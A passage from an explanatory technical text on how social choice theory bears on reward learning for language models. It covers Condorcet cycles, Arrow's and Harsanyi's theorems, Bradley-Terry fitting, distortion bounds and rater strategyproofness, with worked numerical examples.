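Majority voting is not the only rule with this trouble. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered every possible rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into a single ranking for the group. He set four conditions:

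- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule must give a ranking whatever orders people hold.
- *Pareto efficiency*: if everyone prefers *A* to *B*, the group ranks *A* above *B*.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no one person whose preferences always prevail.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's order of *A* and *B* depends only on how each person orders *A* and *B*, and not on what anyone thinks of *C*.

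Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting on each pair meets the last three but fails the first, because for Condorcet's raters it produces a circle instead of a ranking.

A reward model violates independence. It produces a ranking from any set of judgements, and no single rater controls the result. If every pair gets equal weight and the model can give each response any score, it also respects unanimous preferences. By Arrow's theorem, it then cannot satisfy independence as well. A small change to the example shows how it fails. At first, all three responses have equal rewards. If the second rater switches from *B*, *C*, *A* to *B*, *A*, *C*, nobody has changed their mind about *A* and *B*, but *A*'s Borda score rises to 0.67 while *B*'s stays at 0.5. The reward now favours *A* over *B* only because one rater moved *C* below *A*.

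Adding a copy of a response to the pool can change the winner here too. With the original three raters, a second copy of *C* puts *B* first, a second copy of *A* puts *C* first, and a second copy of *B* puts *A* first. When majorities form a circle this evenly, the pool of responses determines the winner.

Arrow's theorem concerns what can happen, and Arrow later remarked that most systems do not work badly all the time. The economist Duncan Black found an important case in which majority preferences never form a circle. In this case, the options lie along a single line, and each person has a favourite point on it and likes options less the further they are from that point in either direction. For example, if three responses differ only in length and each rater has an ideal length, the medium one is nobody's last choice. In Condorcet's example every response is somebody's last choice, so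 raters who produce such a circle must be judging the responses on more than one quality.

### When can a reward match the majorities?

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when no pair is exactly tied, a reward can score the majority's choice higher in every pair if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. It also shows that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough.

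Standard training may not find such scores even when they exist. The Bradley-Terry model has to match the size of each majority as well as its direction, which is a much stricter requirement. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, states it in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the share of raters who hold a preference and the share who disagree. A Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce the data exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. For Condorcet's three raters, each step around the loop contributes log 2, or 0.69, and the total is 2.08.

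The total can be far from zero without any majority cycle. In an example adapted from Xing, 60% of raters prefer *A* to *B*, 60% prefer *A* to *C*, and 88% prefer *B* to *C*, so every majority agrees with the order *A*, *B*, *C*. Going from *A* to *B* to *C* and back to *A* gives 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, and the fitted reward puts *B* above *A*. This resembles the earlier conflict between Borda and majority rule, but here the raters share the same values and would all put *A* first after careful thought. They find the difference between *B* and *C* much easier to notice, and fitting the reward model turns that into a larger difference in reward.

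Researchers sometimes describe any such mismatch as "cyclic" or "intransitive", so it is worth checking which of the two failures a study has measured.

### More responses, more cycles

Liu and colleagues also calculate how likely a majority cycle is. They first assume that each of *m* raters independently picks one of the possible rankings of *n* responses at random, with all rankings equally likely. For three or more raters and three or more responses,

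$$P(\text{at least one Condorcet cycle}) \;\ge\; 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where *c₁* and *c₂* are positive constants that do not depend on the number of raters. The chance of avoiding a cycle therefore shrinks exponentially as responses are added.

Cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows. Three raters can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, so the chance is one in 18 if all rankings are equally likely. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate triples, and the probability that at least one of them is cyclic is 1 − (17/18)^10, or 44%. With 300 responses it is 99.7%. The true figures are higher, since the responses also form many other triples. Adding raters matters far less, raising the chance for a single triple from 5.6% with three raters to a limit of about 8.8%.

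Liu and colleagues' conclusion that reward-based training will fail to represent human preferences effectively is too strong, because real raters don't rank responses at random. Under the paper's first assumption, a correct answer and a page of gibberish would be equally popular. Even with random rankings, which social choice theorists use as a worst case for cycles, the cycles hardly matter when there are many raters. With 10,001 raters, the share preferring one response to another would typically differ from 50% by only half a percentage point, so a model that gave every response the same reward would be nearly right.

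The second version of their result allows some responses to be better than others. Each response *i* has a positive weight λ*ᵢ*. A rater draws a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then draws a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If all weights stay between two fixed limits, the chance of avoiding a cycle still shrinks exponentially with the number of responses, but the constants now depend on the number of raters and those limits.

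This version looks more realistic, but it weakens the case against reward models. The share of the whole population that prefers response *i* to response *j* is λ*ᵢ*/(λ*ᵢ* + λ*ⱼ*), which is exactly the Bradley-Terry model with log λ as the reward. A reward therefore fits the population's preferences perfectly, and cycles appear only because a small panel's majority can differ from the population's. If two responses have weights of 2 and 1, two-thirds of people prefer the better one. A panel of three would vote for the worse one 26% of the time, while a panel of 101 would almost never do so. For a given set of responses with different weights, a developer could remove these cycles by hiring more raters, but that would not resolve the disagreement among Condorcet's three camps.

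The bound also counts a cycle anywhere in the list, including one among responses that nobody would want the model to write. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle with majorities of 51% to 54%, and a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53%. No reward can match every majority here, but despite the cycle, the fourth response is a Condorcet winner and has the highest Borda score, so standard training would rank it first. A policy under strong optimisation produces mostly top-ranked responses, so whether a Condorcet winner exists matters more for training than whether there is a cycle. If there is no winner, there must be a cycle.

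Random rankings make a Condorcet winner unlikely too, but the probability falls much more slowly. For three raters, it is roughly proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of responses, so quadrupling the responses roughly halves it. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, established the exact rate for odd numbers of raters with equally likely rankings, and Liu and colleagues extended it, up to logarithmic factors, to unequal weights. In simulations with 25 voters and random rankings, 8.4% of elections with three candidates and 47.5% of those with ten had no Condorcet winner.

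### How often do elections produce cycles?

Real elections have far fewer. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for Condorcet winners in three sets of official elections and in a large collection of online polls:

| Elections | Number | Average voters | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, ranked-choice | 538 | 70,794 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 5,125 | 14 (1.3%) |
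| Australian states and mayors | 328 | 48,475 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 33 (polls with a winner) | 5,884 (26%) |

One of the two American cases was a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California. Head to head, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. There would have been no cycle if a few dozen voters had ranked the candidates differently.

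The polls usually have more options than the official elections, many are on trivial questions, and some of the 26% may be ties. But the number of voters seems to matter a great deal. Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service, analysed an earlier set of its polls and found cycles in 17% of those with at least 10 votes but only 2.1% of those with at least 100.

How often a Condorcet winner exists also depends on what is being ranked. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) examines a broad collection of rankings, including both votes and sports results such as the Tour de France, and 86% have a Condorcet winner. Among rankings of cities, only 37% have one, and in another 28% some city is unbeaten but tied with at least one other. A city can be cheap, safe or exciting, and its rank on one quality may be a poor guide to its rank on the others.

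Cycles become common when very few voters with conflicting standards rank many options. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures of AI performance as the voters and language models as the candidates. It uses results from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and six measures, including accuracy, running time and length of output. In 51 of the 57 subjects, at least one set of three measures produced a cycle among some of the models. The high count is unsurprising, because the paper tested all 20 possible sets of three for each subject and fast models are often less accurate. This result does not show how often people's opinions form cycles, but a developer who combines several automatic scores by majority vote should expect some.

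A typical preference dataset has only one to five judgements of each pair, fewer than even the small online polls. Majority labels based on so few judgements could easily contain cycles that would disappear if thousands of people judged the same responses.

### How often do cycles occur in preference data?

Very few published sources report how often majority cycles occur in human judgements of individual AI responses, and common ways of collecting data make these rates hard to measure. Measuring a majority cycle among three responses requires several people to judge all three pairs, but datasets like OpenAI's have mostly one label per comparison. OpenAI also had raters rank several responses at once. Such a ranking cannot contain a cycle, so it hides any inconsistency within one rater's judgements.

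The best large source of human votes is Chatbot Arena, a website where people see anonymous answers from two AI models and choose the better one. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million of its votes on 129 models and found clear departures from the Bradley-Terry model, mostly between closely related models. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive contests, but their results against other models implied 60.3%. For different versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the Bradley-Terry scores predicted.

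These departures can occur without the majority preferences forming a circle. In the model that Bakshi and colleagues fitted, a close relationship multiplies the gap between two scores, which makes a win more lopsided but never reverses it. Their correction barely changed the order of the leaderboard. They also tried models that allow cycles, and these predicted unseen votes almost no better than ordinary scores did. This is good evidence that cycles play little part in comparisons between AI models. However, the votes on each pair of AI models come from many prompts and people, so cycles among the responses to a particular prompt could cancel out.

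Xing also studied Chatbot Arena votes and found a "cyclic component" too large to be sampling noise. This means that the log-odds do not add up to zero around loops, which can happen without a majority cycle. The two papers therefore agree that a single score per model distorts the odds, but they disagree about the cause. Xing attributes the distortion to people missing differences that are hard to see, which should make votes between similar models less decisive. Bakshi and colleagues found these votes more decisive, and suggest that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ.

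AI judges are easier to test because a researcher can ask them about every pair. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies two situations that lead these judges to form circular preferences: when answers are almost equal in quality, and when they differ on several qualities at once. The first is harmless, since either order would do, but the second is more troublesome because the judge has no settled way to weigh one quality against another.

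Developers generally treat cycles as errors. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) found that removing cycles from AI judges' preferences improved results in choosing responses, ranking models and training them. It concludes that most of the cycles were noise. This is plausible for AI judges, but the test is biased towards that conclusion because a benchmark that scores answers or ranks models already assumes a consistent order.

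*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, checks raw labels against a trusted reward model. It corrects labels that form a cycle and contradict that model, or gives them less weight. A reward model can't represent a cycle, so it must contradict at least one label even when the cycle reflects people's real preferences. The paper reports that cycles are more common on subjective prompts. People are also more likely to hold different values on those prompts, so the procedure may remove real disagreement along with careless mistakes.

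Natural cycles are rare enough, or hard enough to find, that researchers have built their own. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) used responses with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and changed which quality decided each comparison so that the preferences formed a circle. This is a fair test of whether a method can represent cycles, but it doesn't show how common they are. The gains from modelling cycles look small on ordinary data. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) added a cyclic part to the reward of one small model and gained 1.2 percentage points on a standard benchmark, though other methods train on cyclic preferences directly.

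### Circles in one person's choices

A single rater can also choose in a circle. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) mentions that intransitive data can arise from pooling groups of people with different preferences or from judging different pairs on different features. It cites two standard references on intransitive preferences, a 1954 article by the mathematician Kenneth May and a 1969 article by the psychologist Amos Tversky.

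A single rater's choices can form a Condorcet cycle just as a group's can, with the qualities the rater cares about in place of voters. Suppose a rater cares about accuracy, clarity and brevity, and picks whichever response is better on at least two of them. If three responses rank *A*, *B*, *C* on accuracy, *B*, *C*, *A* on clarity, and *C*, *A*, *B* on brevity, the rater will choose *A* over *B*, *B* over *C*, and *C* over *A*.

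Ignoring small differences can also make preferences circular. Suppose *A* is the longest and most accurate response, *B* is slightly shorter and less accurate than *A*, and *C* is slightly shorter and less accurate than *B*. A rater who overlooks slight inaccuracies will choose *B* over *A* and *C* over *B*, because each is shorter. But the difference in accuracy between *A* and *C* is large enough to notice, so the same rater chooses *A* over *C*.

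Preference shares sometimes reveal that individual raters must be inconsistent. Anyone with a consistent ranking agrees with at least one and at most two of the statements "*A* beats *B*", "*B* beats *C*" and "*C* beats *A*". If the same raters judge all three pairs, and all of them are consistent, then

$$1 \;\le\; P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) + P(C \succ A) \;\le\; 2$$

Two-thirds of Condorcet's three raters agree with each of the three statements, so the shares add up to 2, the upper limit when no rater's own preferences are circular. If 80% of a group agreed with each statement, the shares would add up to 2.4, and at least 40% of the raters would need to have circular preferences themselves.

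A total between 1 and 2 doesn't show whether the circle comes from disagreement between raters or from inconsistency within each rater. Shares of two-thirds could come from three consistent raters who disagree, or from a crowd of identical raters who each followed the circle two times out of three. The developer has a conflict between people to settle only in the first case, because in the second everyone has the same unstable preference. To tell the cases apart, a developer would need the same raters to judge all three pairs, ideally more than once.

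### Several orderings behind one set of choices

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) applied Condorcet's idea to AI models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asking whether a model's inconsistent choices could come from a mixture of several consistent rankings. Seven open-weight language models compared 50 items in each of four tasks. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two cities, the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit. The last task came from Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. The researchers varied the wording and the order of the options to rule out simple biases.

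The first test used strong stochastic transitivity. If *A* beats *B* at least half the time, and *B* beats *C* at least half the time, then *A* must beat *C* at least as often as the larger of those two rates. This is much stricter than requiring that majority preferences not form a circle. Win rates of 60% for *A* over *B*, 60% for *B* over *C* and 55% for *A* over *C* would violate it, even though the order *A*, *B*, *C* is clear. The models violated the standard more than one noisy ranking could explain in nearly every combination of model and task. Some of their choices also formed circles. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete.

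The researchers then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models. For each comparison, the mixture picks one ranking at random, with fixed probabilities, and uses that ranking's scores. In most cases it predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

The method found three rankings in people's answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas. The largest, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protected doctors and executives at their expense, and the remaining 15% had no clear interpretation. A single reward for these dilemmas would conceal a sizeable minority view with nearly opposite priorities. But the weights describe comparisons, so 26% need not mean that 26% of people hold the second view. Some people may switch between views from one dilemma to the next.

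Several rankings can also come from confusion about a fact rather than from several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest American city, third in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one. Keeping all of those rankings would only preserve the mistake.

The mixture also leaves some inconsistency unexplained. On the moral dilemmas, Google's Gemma 4 31B violated strong stochastic transitivity more than noise could explain, yet the method recovered only one ranking for it. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish a mixture of rankings from errors correlated between items, and that they have no evidence beyond the choices that the recovered rankings are real.

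## Can raters' utilities be averaged instead?

Averaging people's utilities cannot produce circular preferences, and unlike majority voting, it accounts for how much people care. The target is then mean utility, the average of how much each person values a response, measured on a scale that means the same for everyone. According to an economic argument from 1955, a rational planner who respects everyone's preferences must use something very close to mean utility.

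### Harsanyi's theorem

The argument comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who imagined a planner ranking options on behalf of a group. The options include gambles, such as an even chance of *A* or *B*. A policy is a gamble in this sense, because it writes each response with some probability. Harsanyi's theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences among gambles obey the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so each person *i* has a utility function *uᵢ* and prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.
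- The planner's preferences obey the same axioms.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the planner.

It follows that the planner's utility function *W* is a weighted sum of everyone else's, plus a constant:

$$W(x) = c + \sum_i w_i\,u_i(x)$$

If the planner also favours every change that somebody wants and nobody opposes, the weights can all be positive.

The proof represents each gamble as a list of everyone's expected utilities. By the third premise, the planner values two gambles with the same list equally, so *W* depends only on the list. An even mixture of two gambles has a list halfway between theirs, and by the second premise, its value to the planner is also halfway between their values. A function that treats every mixture this way must be a weighted sum of the listed utilities plus a constant. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers only rules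 based on rankings alone, and Harsanyi's planner uses utilities.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if the planner violates the third premise, unanimity, only slightly, the planner's utility stays close to a weighted sum.

The second premise is more open to dispute. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that it leaves no room for fair procedures. If two people equally need a single dose of medicine, a planner who weights them equally must be indifferent between giving it to the first person and tossing a coin, though many people think the coin is fairer. A mean also ignores how utility is spread among people. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both have a mean of 2, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first.

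The data also differ from what the theorem assumes. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) takes mean utility as the target for reward learning and cites axioms of this kind to support that choice, but it notes that its utilities describe definite outcomes rather than gambles.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* by considering what can be inferred from people's choices. They divide users into types, each with its own reward function, and look for a single reward to train on. The zero point of each type's rewards is arbitrary, so a sensible target should not depend on it.

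Suppose one type of rater values *A* at 1 and *B* at 2, and another values *A* at 3 and *B* at 0. A rule that protects the worst-off type picks *A*, because its lowest value is 1 and *B*'s is 0. If the second type's values are 8 and 5 instead, that type still makes the same choices, but *B*'s lowest value is now 2, so the rule picks *B*. The sum of the values is higher for *A* in both cases, at 4 to 2 in the first and 9 to 7 in the second.

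Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak technical conditions, only a weighted sum plus a constant gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the choices. They consider equal weights the natural choice, because unequal weights count some people more than others, but they call the choice of rule a social and policy question. Their proof covers what comparisons can support, so it doesn't settle what is fair. A developer with independent evidence about how badly off people are, such as reports of harm, could still use a rule that depends on utility levels.

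### Putting people on one scale

Neither result determines the weights. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten doesn't change the preferences they describe, but it makes that person count ten times as much in an unweighted average. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that a theorem like Harsanyi's cannot guarantee equal weights unless the size of a unit of utility is meaningful. *Measure of Morality* (2025) adds an impartiality condition, under which swapping people's utility levels makes no difference to the planner. This gives equal weights, but it assumes that a utility of 5 is the same for one person as for another.

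Developers could rescale each person's utilities before averaging them. They could set the worst response to 0 and either set the best to 1 or make the utilities sum to 1. They could also divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which measures how spread out they are, as the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed in 2013.

Suppose one rater values *A* at 1, *C* at 0.55, and *B* and *D* at 0. Another values *B* at 1, *C* and *D* at 0.5, and *A* at 0. Each rescaling gives a different winner:

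| Rescaling | Sum for *A* | Sum for *B* | Sum for *C* | Sum for *D* | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 0, best 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.50 | *C* |
| Total of 1 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.25 | *A* |
| Standard deviation of 1 | 2.39 | 2.83 | 2.73 | 1.41 | *B* |

Fixing the total reduces the second rater's influence because that rater likes more of the responses. Dividing by the standard deviation increases it, because the second rater's values are less spread out. Without *D*, which neither rater likes best, all three rescalings choose *C*. The winner can therefore depend on whether a language model generated *D*, as it can under the Borda count.

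*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives equal weights by assuming that each person has an extreme option outside the menu that is comparable with everyone else's. Fixed reference points would stop *D* from mattering, but it is hard to say what they should be for a chatbot. A scale that runs from 0 to 1 on every prompt treats the worst answer to a request for a limerick as just as serious as the worst answer to a question about drug doses, which could kill someone.

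Statistical models of choice usually derive a common unit of utility from how inconsistently people choose. In the Bradley-Terry model, a utility gap of 1 means a person picks the better response 73% of the time, and researchers commonly apply this scale to everyone. Someone who picks *A* 99% of the time then has a gap of 4.6. That person may have a preference 4.6 times as strong as someone who picks *A* 73% of the time, or may just read more carefully. If only careful reading explains the difference, averaging gives careful raters more influence even though nobody decided it should.

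### Why choices do not reveal the average

Even with a common scale, rankings are compatible with very different averages. Of the 100 raters in the Borda example, 55 rank the responses *A*, *B*, *C* and 45 rank them *B*, *C*, *A*. Both of these sets of utilities fit those rankings:

| | 55 raters' values for *A*, *B*, *C* | 45 raters' values for *A*, *B*, *C* | Mean for *A* | Mean for *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
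| First case | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.945 |
| Second case | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.8, 1, 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.505 |

A pooled reward model follows the Borda scores, so it ranks *B* first in both cases. *B* is the better response by a wide margin in the first case, but in the second its mean utility is only 55% of *A*'s.

These raters always choose the response they value more. Real people waver, and wavering carries some information, since a person with a strong preference wavers less. But pooling can destroy that information as well. Suppose that 40 people prefer *A* by 5 units, 60 prefer *B* by 2, and each chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model. *A*'s supporters pick it 99.3% of the time and the others pick it 11.9% of the time, so *A* gets about 47% of all choices:

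$$0.4 \times \sigma(5) + 0.6 \times \sigma(-2) \approx 0.47$$

*A* still has the higher mean utility, by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8. But the fitted reward is 0.12 higher for *B*. If a policy started out writing both equally often, training it on that reward with a drift penalty coefficient of 0.1 would make it write *B* about three and a half times as often as *A*.

A population in which everyone prefers *B* by 0.12 would also choose *A* 47% of the time. The two populations produce the same data, even though *A* has the higher mean utility in one and *B* in the other, and a million more comparisons from new raters would not distinguish them. This happens because the logistic curve flattens as the utility gap grows. Raising the gap from 0 to 5 increases a person's chance of choosing the preferred option from 50% to 99.3%, but raising it from 5 to 10 increases that chance only to 99.995%, so making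 a strong preference even stronger barely changes the data.

Shirali and colleagues prove that without information about the raters, no method can reliably learn which response has the highest mean utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues, and later Procaccia and colleagues, had proved narrower versions. Halpern and colleagues identify the exception, which occurs when the probability of choosing one response over another rises linearly with the difference in their utilities. Average choices would then reveal average utilities.

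Shirali and colleagues also looked for the conflict in Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They estimated a utility for each answer among Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The Borda count ranked the third answer highest, although it was each group's second or third preference, while mean utility favoured "not at all likely". The utilities come from how many people in each group gave each answer, so an answer that was popular among Republicans counts as one that Republicans want strongly. This is a weakness because the survey did not measure how strongly anyone felt.

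### How much can be lost?

Even when raters' utilities can't be averaged directly, it matters how far a method can fall short of the best average. Distortion measures this shortfall as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable mean utility to the mean utility the method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, the method delivers half of what was possible.

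Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated the distortion for several training methods. They assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person prefers *y* to *z* with probability σ(η(*u(y)* − *u(z)*)). η (which they write as β) is the same for everyone, and the higher it is, the more reliably people choose what they value more. The main bounds assume unlimited data, so the loss they measure comes from asking only which option people prefer, rather than from a small sample.

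If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below this figure when there are many responses:

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}} \;=\; \frac{\eta/4}{\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12}$$

The loss arises because choices can exaggerate weak preferences relative to strong ones, and the right-hand side gives the largest possible exaggeration. Its numerator is how steeply the choice probability rises with the utility difference when a person is nearly indifferent. Its denominator is how much the probability rises as that difference goes from 0 to 1. For η = 5 these are 1.25 and 0.49, so the exaggeration can reach a factor of 2.53.

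The worst case occurs when a few people care a great deal and many barely care. With η = 5, suppose 2.5% of people value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.01. Raters then split evenly on every pair of responses, so the special response can't be identified from the data. Its mean utility is 0.025, and that of every other response is just under 0.01. A method that has to guess among many responses will almost always miss the special one.

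Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average in pairwise comparisons, achieves the best possible figure. Standard reward learning does worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most the square of that figure if there is no penalty for drifting:

| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible distortion, achieved by Nash learning | Upper limit for standard reward learning |
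|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large η, the true distortion of standard reward learning is between about η and η²/4. The upper bound contains a square because its proof compares the Borda winner with the pool of responses it competed with, then compares that pool with the best response, and the exaggeration can enter at both steps. The proof for Nash learning compares the trained policy directly with the best one, so the exaggeration can enter only once. All the bounds grow with η because a higher η means people choose more consistently, which reveals less about how much they care.

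Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on where zero is on the utility scale. In the worst case above, the loss is about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every utility were 0.5 higher, the choices and the loss would be the same, but the ratio would fall from 2.53 to 1.03. Such a constant has no meaning in either Harsanyi's theorem or the result of Shirali and colleagues. The bounds are useful for comparing methods on equal terms, but a distortion of 5 does not mean that users of a real system would be five times better off with another one.

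Measured losses can be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one training comparison per person, then measured the results on held-out ratings. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 in the worst-served group. A method that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced this to 1.08. They also prove that a group's distortion approaches 1 if nearly all its members share a favourite and the policy is free to choose it. Choosing among four coffees is a much easier problem than open-ended text, and because the comparisons were simulated, the experiment did not test whether people really choose as the theory assumes.

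A total also doesn't show who bears the loss. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) traces that loss to individual participants and groups.

### What the drift penalty changes

Gölz and colleagues also account for the drift penalty by comparing each method with the best policy within the same distance of the starting model. The bound on Nash learning's distortion still holds for any starting model, any permitted distance and any way of choosing which pairs to compare. Under standard reward learning, distortion can grow exponentially with η, and it can be unbounded if developers do not draw the two responses in a pair independently.

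An example based on their proof, with η = 10 and 10,000 people, shows how this happens. Of these people, 9,998 value *C* at 1, *A* at 0.1 and *B* at 0, while the other two value *B* at 1 and the other options at 0. Mean utility is about 0.1 for *A* and 0.0002 for *B*. But *A* beats *C* 0.022% of the time and *B* beats *C* 0.025% of the time, because *B*'s two supporters outweigh *A*'s slightly better chance with everyone else. If *C* appears in all but one or two of every 100,000 comparisons, the reward model therefore scores *B* above *A*.

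That would be harmless if the policy could write *C*, which has the highest reward. But if the starting model almost never writes *C*, the penalty leaves only *A* and *B*, and training pushes the policy towards *B*, whose mean utility is 500 times lower than *A*'s.

The example only works if the pool of compared responses looks nothing like the starting model's own output. Gölz and colleagues say they don't know how bad the distortion can be when the two match. A mismatch is plausible when a developer reuses comparisons collected from another model, but one this extreme is unlikely. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, revisits the exponential result by analysing reward clipping, which limits how extreme a reward can be. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, and the later one's subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

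### Asking for more than one choice

Several of these limits come from asking each person only one question and not recording who answered. Suppose the developer asks everyone the same question twice. In the population of 40 and 60, about 40% of people would choose *A* both times. In the population where everyone slightly prefers *B*, only 22% would. The developer can therefore use repeated answers from the same person to distinguish populations that look identical when each person answers once.

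Shirali and colleagues use such pairs of answers to estimate how much utility gaps vary between people, then use that estimate to correct direct preference optimisation (DPO). The developer needs to know that both answers came from the same person, but not who that person is. The correction is an approximation that works best when people's utilities don't differ too much, so it would not be accurate for the 40 and 60.

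If every type of user judges every pair, a developer can recover the average utility exactly by training only on unanimous panels. When the Bradley-Terry model holds and the types are equally common, the log-odds that a unanimous panel favours *A* equal the sum of its members' utility gaps. For example, if two of five types prefer *A* by 5 and the other three prefer *B* by 2, the sum is 4, and dividing by five gives the correct mean of 0.8. But these five would agree only about once in 590 attempts. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any training loss of this direct kind that finds the right policy must discard every case of disagreement.

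Shirali and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with eight billion parameters, using three simulated types of rater who preferred short, medium-length and long text. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average in 89.6% of test cases, and one trained on unanimous labels agreed in 93.9%. To get the unanimous labels, they resampled the simulated raters' answers until all the raters agreed, which would be expensive with real people. They also suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but requires knowing each rater's type.

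Halpern and colleagues review work showing that two comparisons per rater can reveal the full mix of rater types in a population, assuming each rater's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the response. A developer could then optimise mean utility or a more egalitarian goal. Under other assumptions, asking raters to pick the best of three responses can reveal nearly as much. For example, it can distinguish two groups of raters with identical preference shares but different first choices.

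More comparisons don't always help. The 100 raters have the same complete rankings in both versions of the example, so if they always answer consistently, asking them more questions about which of *A*, *B* and *C* they prefer wouldn't distinguish the two versions. The additional information has to come from inconsistencies in the raters' answers, from assumptions about their utilities, or from something other than choices.

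One such source is the time people take to answer. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a standard model from psychology in which a person gathers evidence for each option until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences usually produce fast answers. The paper shows that choices and response times together are enough to recover the population's average preference, even from anonymous raters. It notes that standard datasets do not yet record these times but could easily do so. The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so a cautious rater or a slow reader could appear to have weak preferences. Response times, like rating scores, may therefore not be comparable between people.

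### When raters exaggerate

Averaging people's 0-to-10 scores for each response rewards those who exaggerate. In the earlier table of three raters, *B* won on honest scores, but the first rater, who likes *A* best, could make *A* win by giving *B* a 1 instead of a 9.

The third rater, whose honest scores were 5, 0 and 10, can respond by lowering *A* from 5 to 0. *A* then averages 3.3 and *B* 3.7, so *C* wins with 4, even though it had the lowest honest average and the first rater, who started the exaggeration, values it at 0. When people choose their scores to influence the result, those scores don't reliably measure how much they care.

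Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study the same problem when raters compare responses. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by answering dishonestly. They show that two existing methods designed for raters with different preferences are not strategyproof, and that in one of them a single dishonest rater can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad. The rater does this by pretending to care strongly about a feature nobody cares about, which gives them disproportionate influence on the policy.

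Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, any strategyproof method, meaning one where no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, delivers at most 1/*k* of the best possible mean utility in the worst case. Their proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns voting rules that nobody can manipulate. In the form they use, such a rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one voter can be very bad for everyone else, and the two fixed options may both be worthless.

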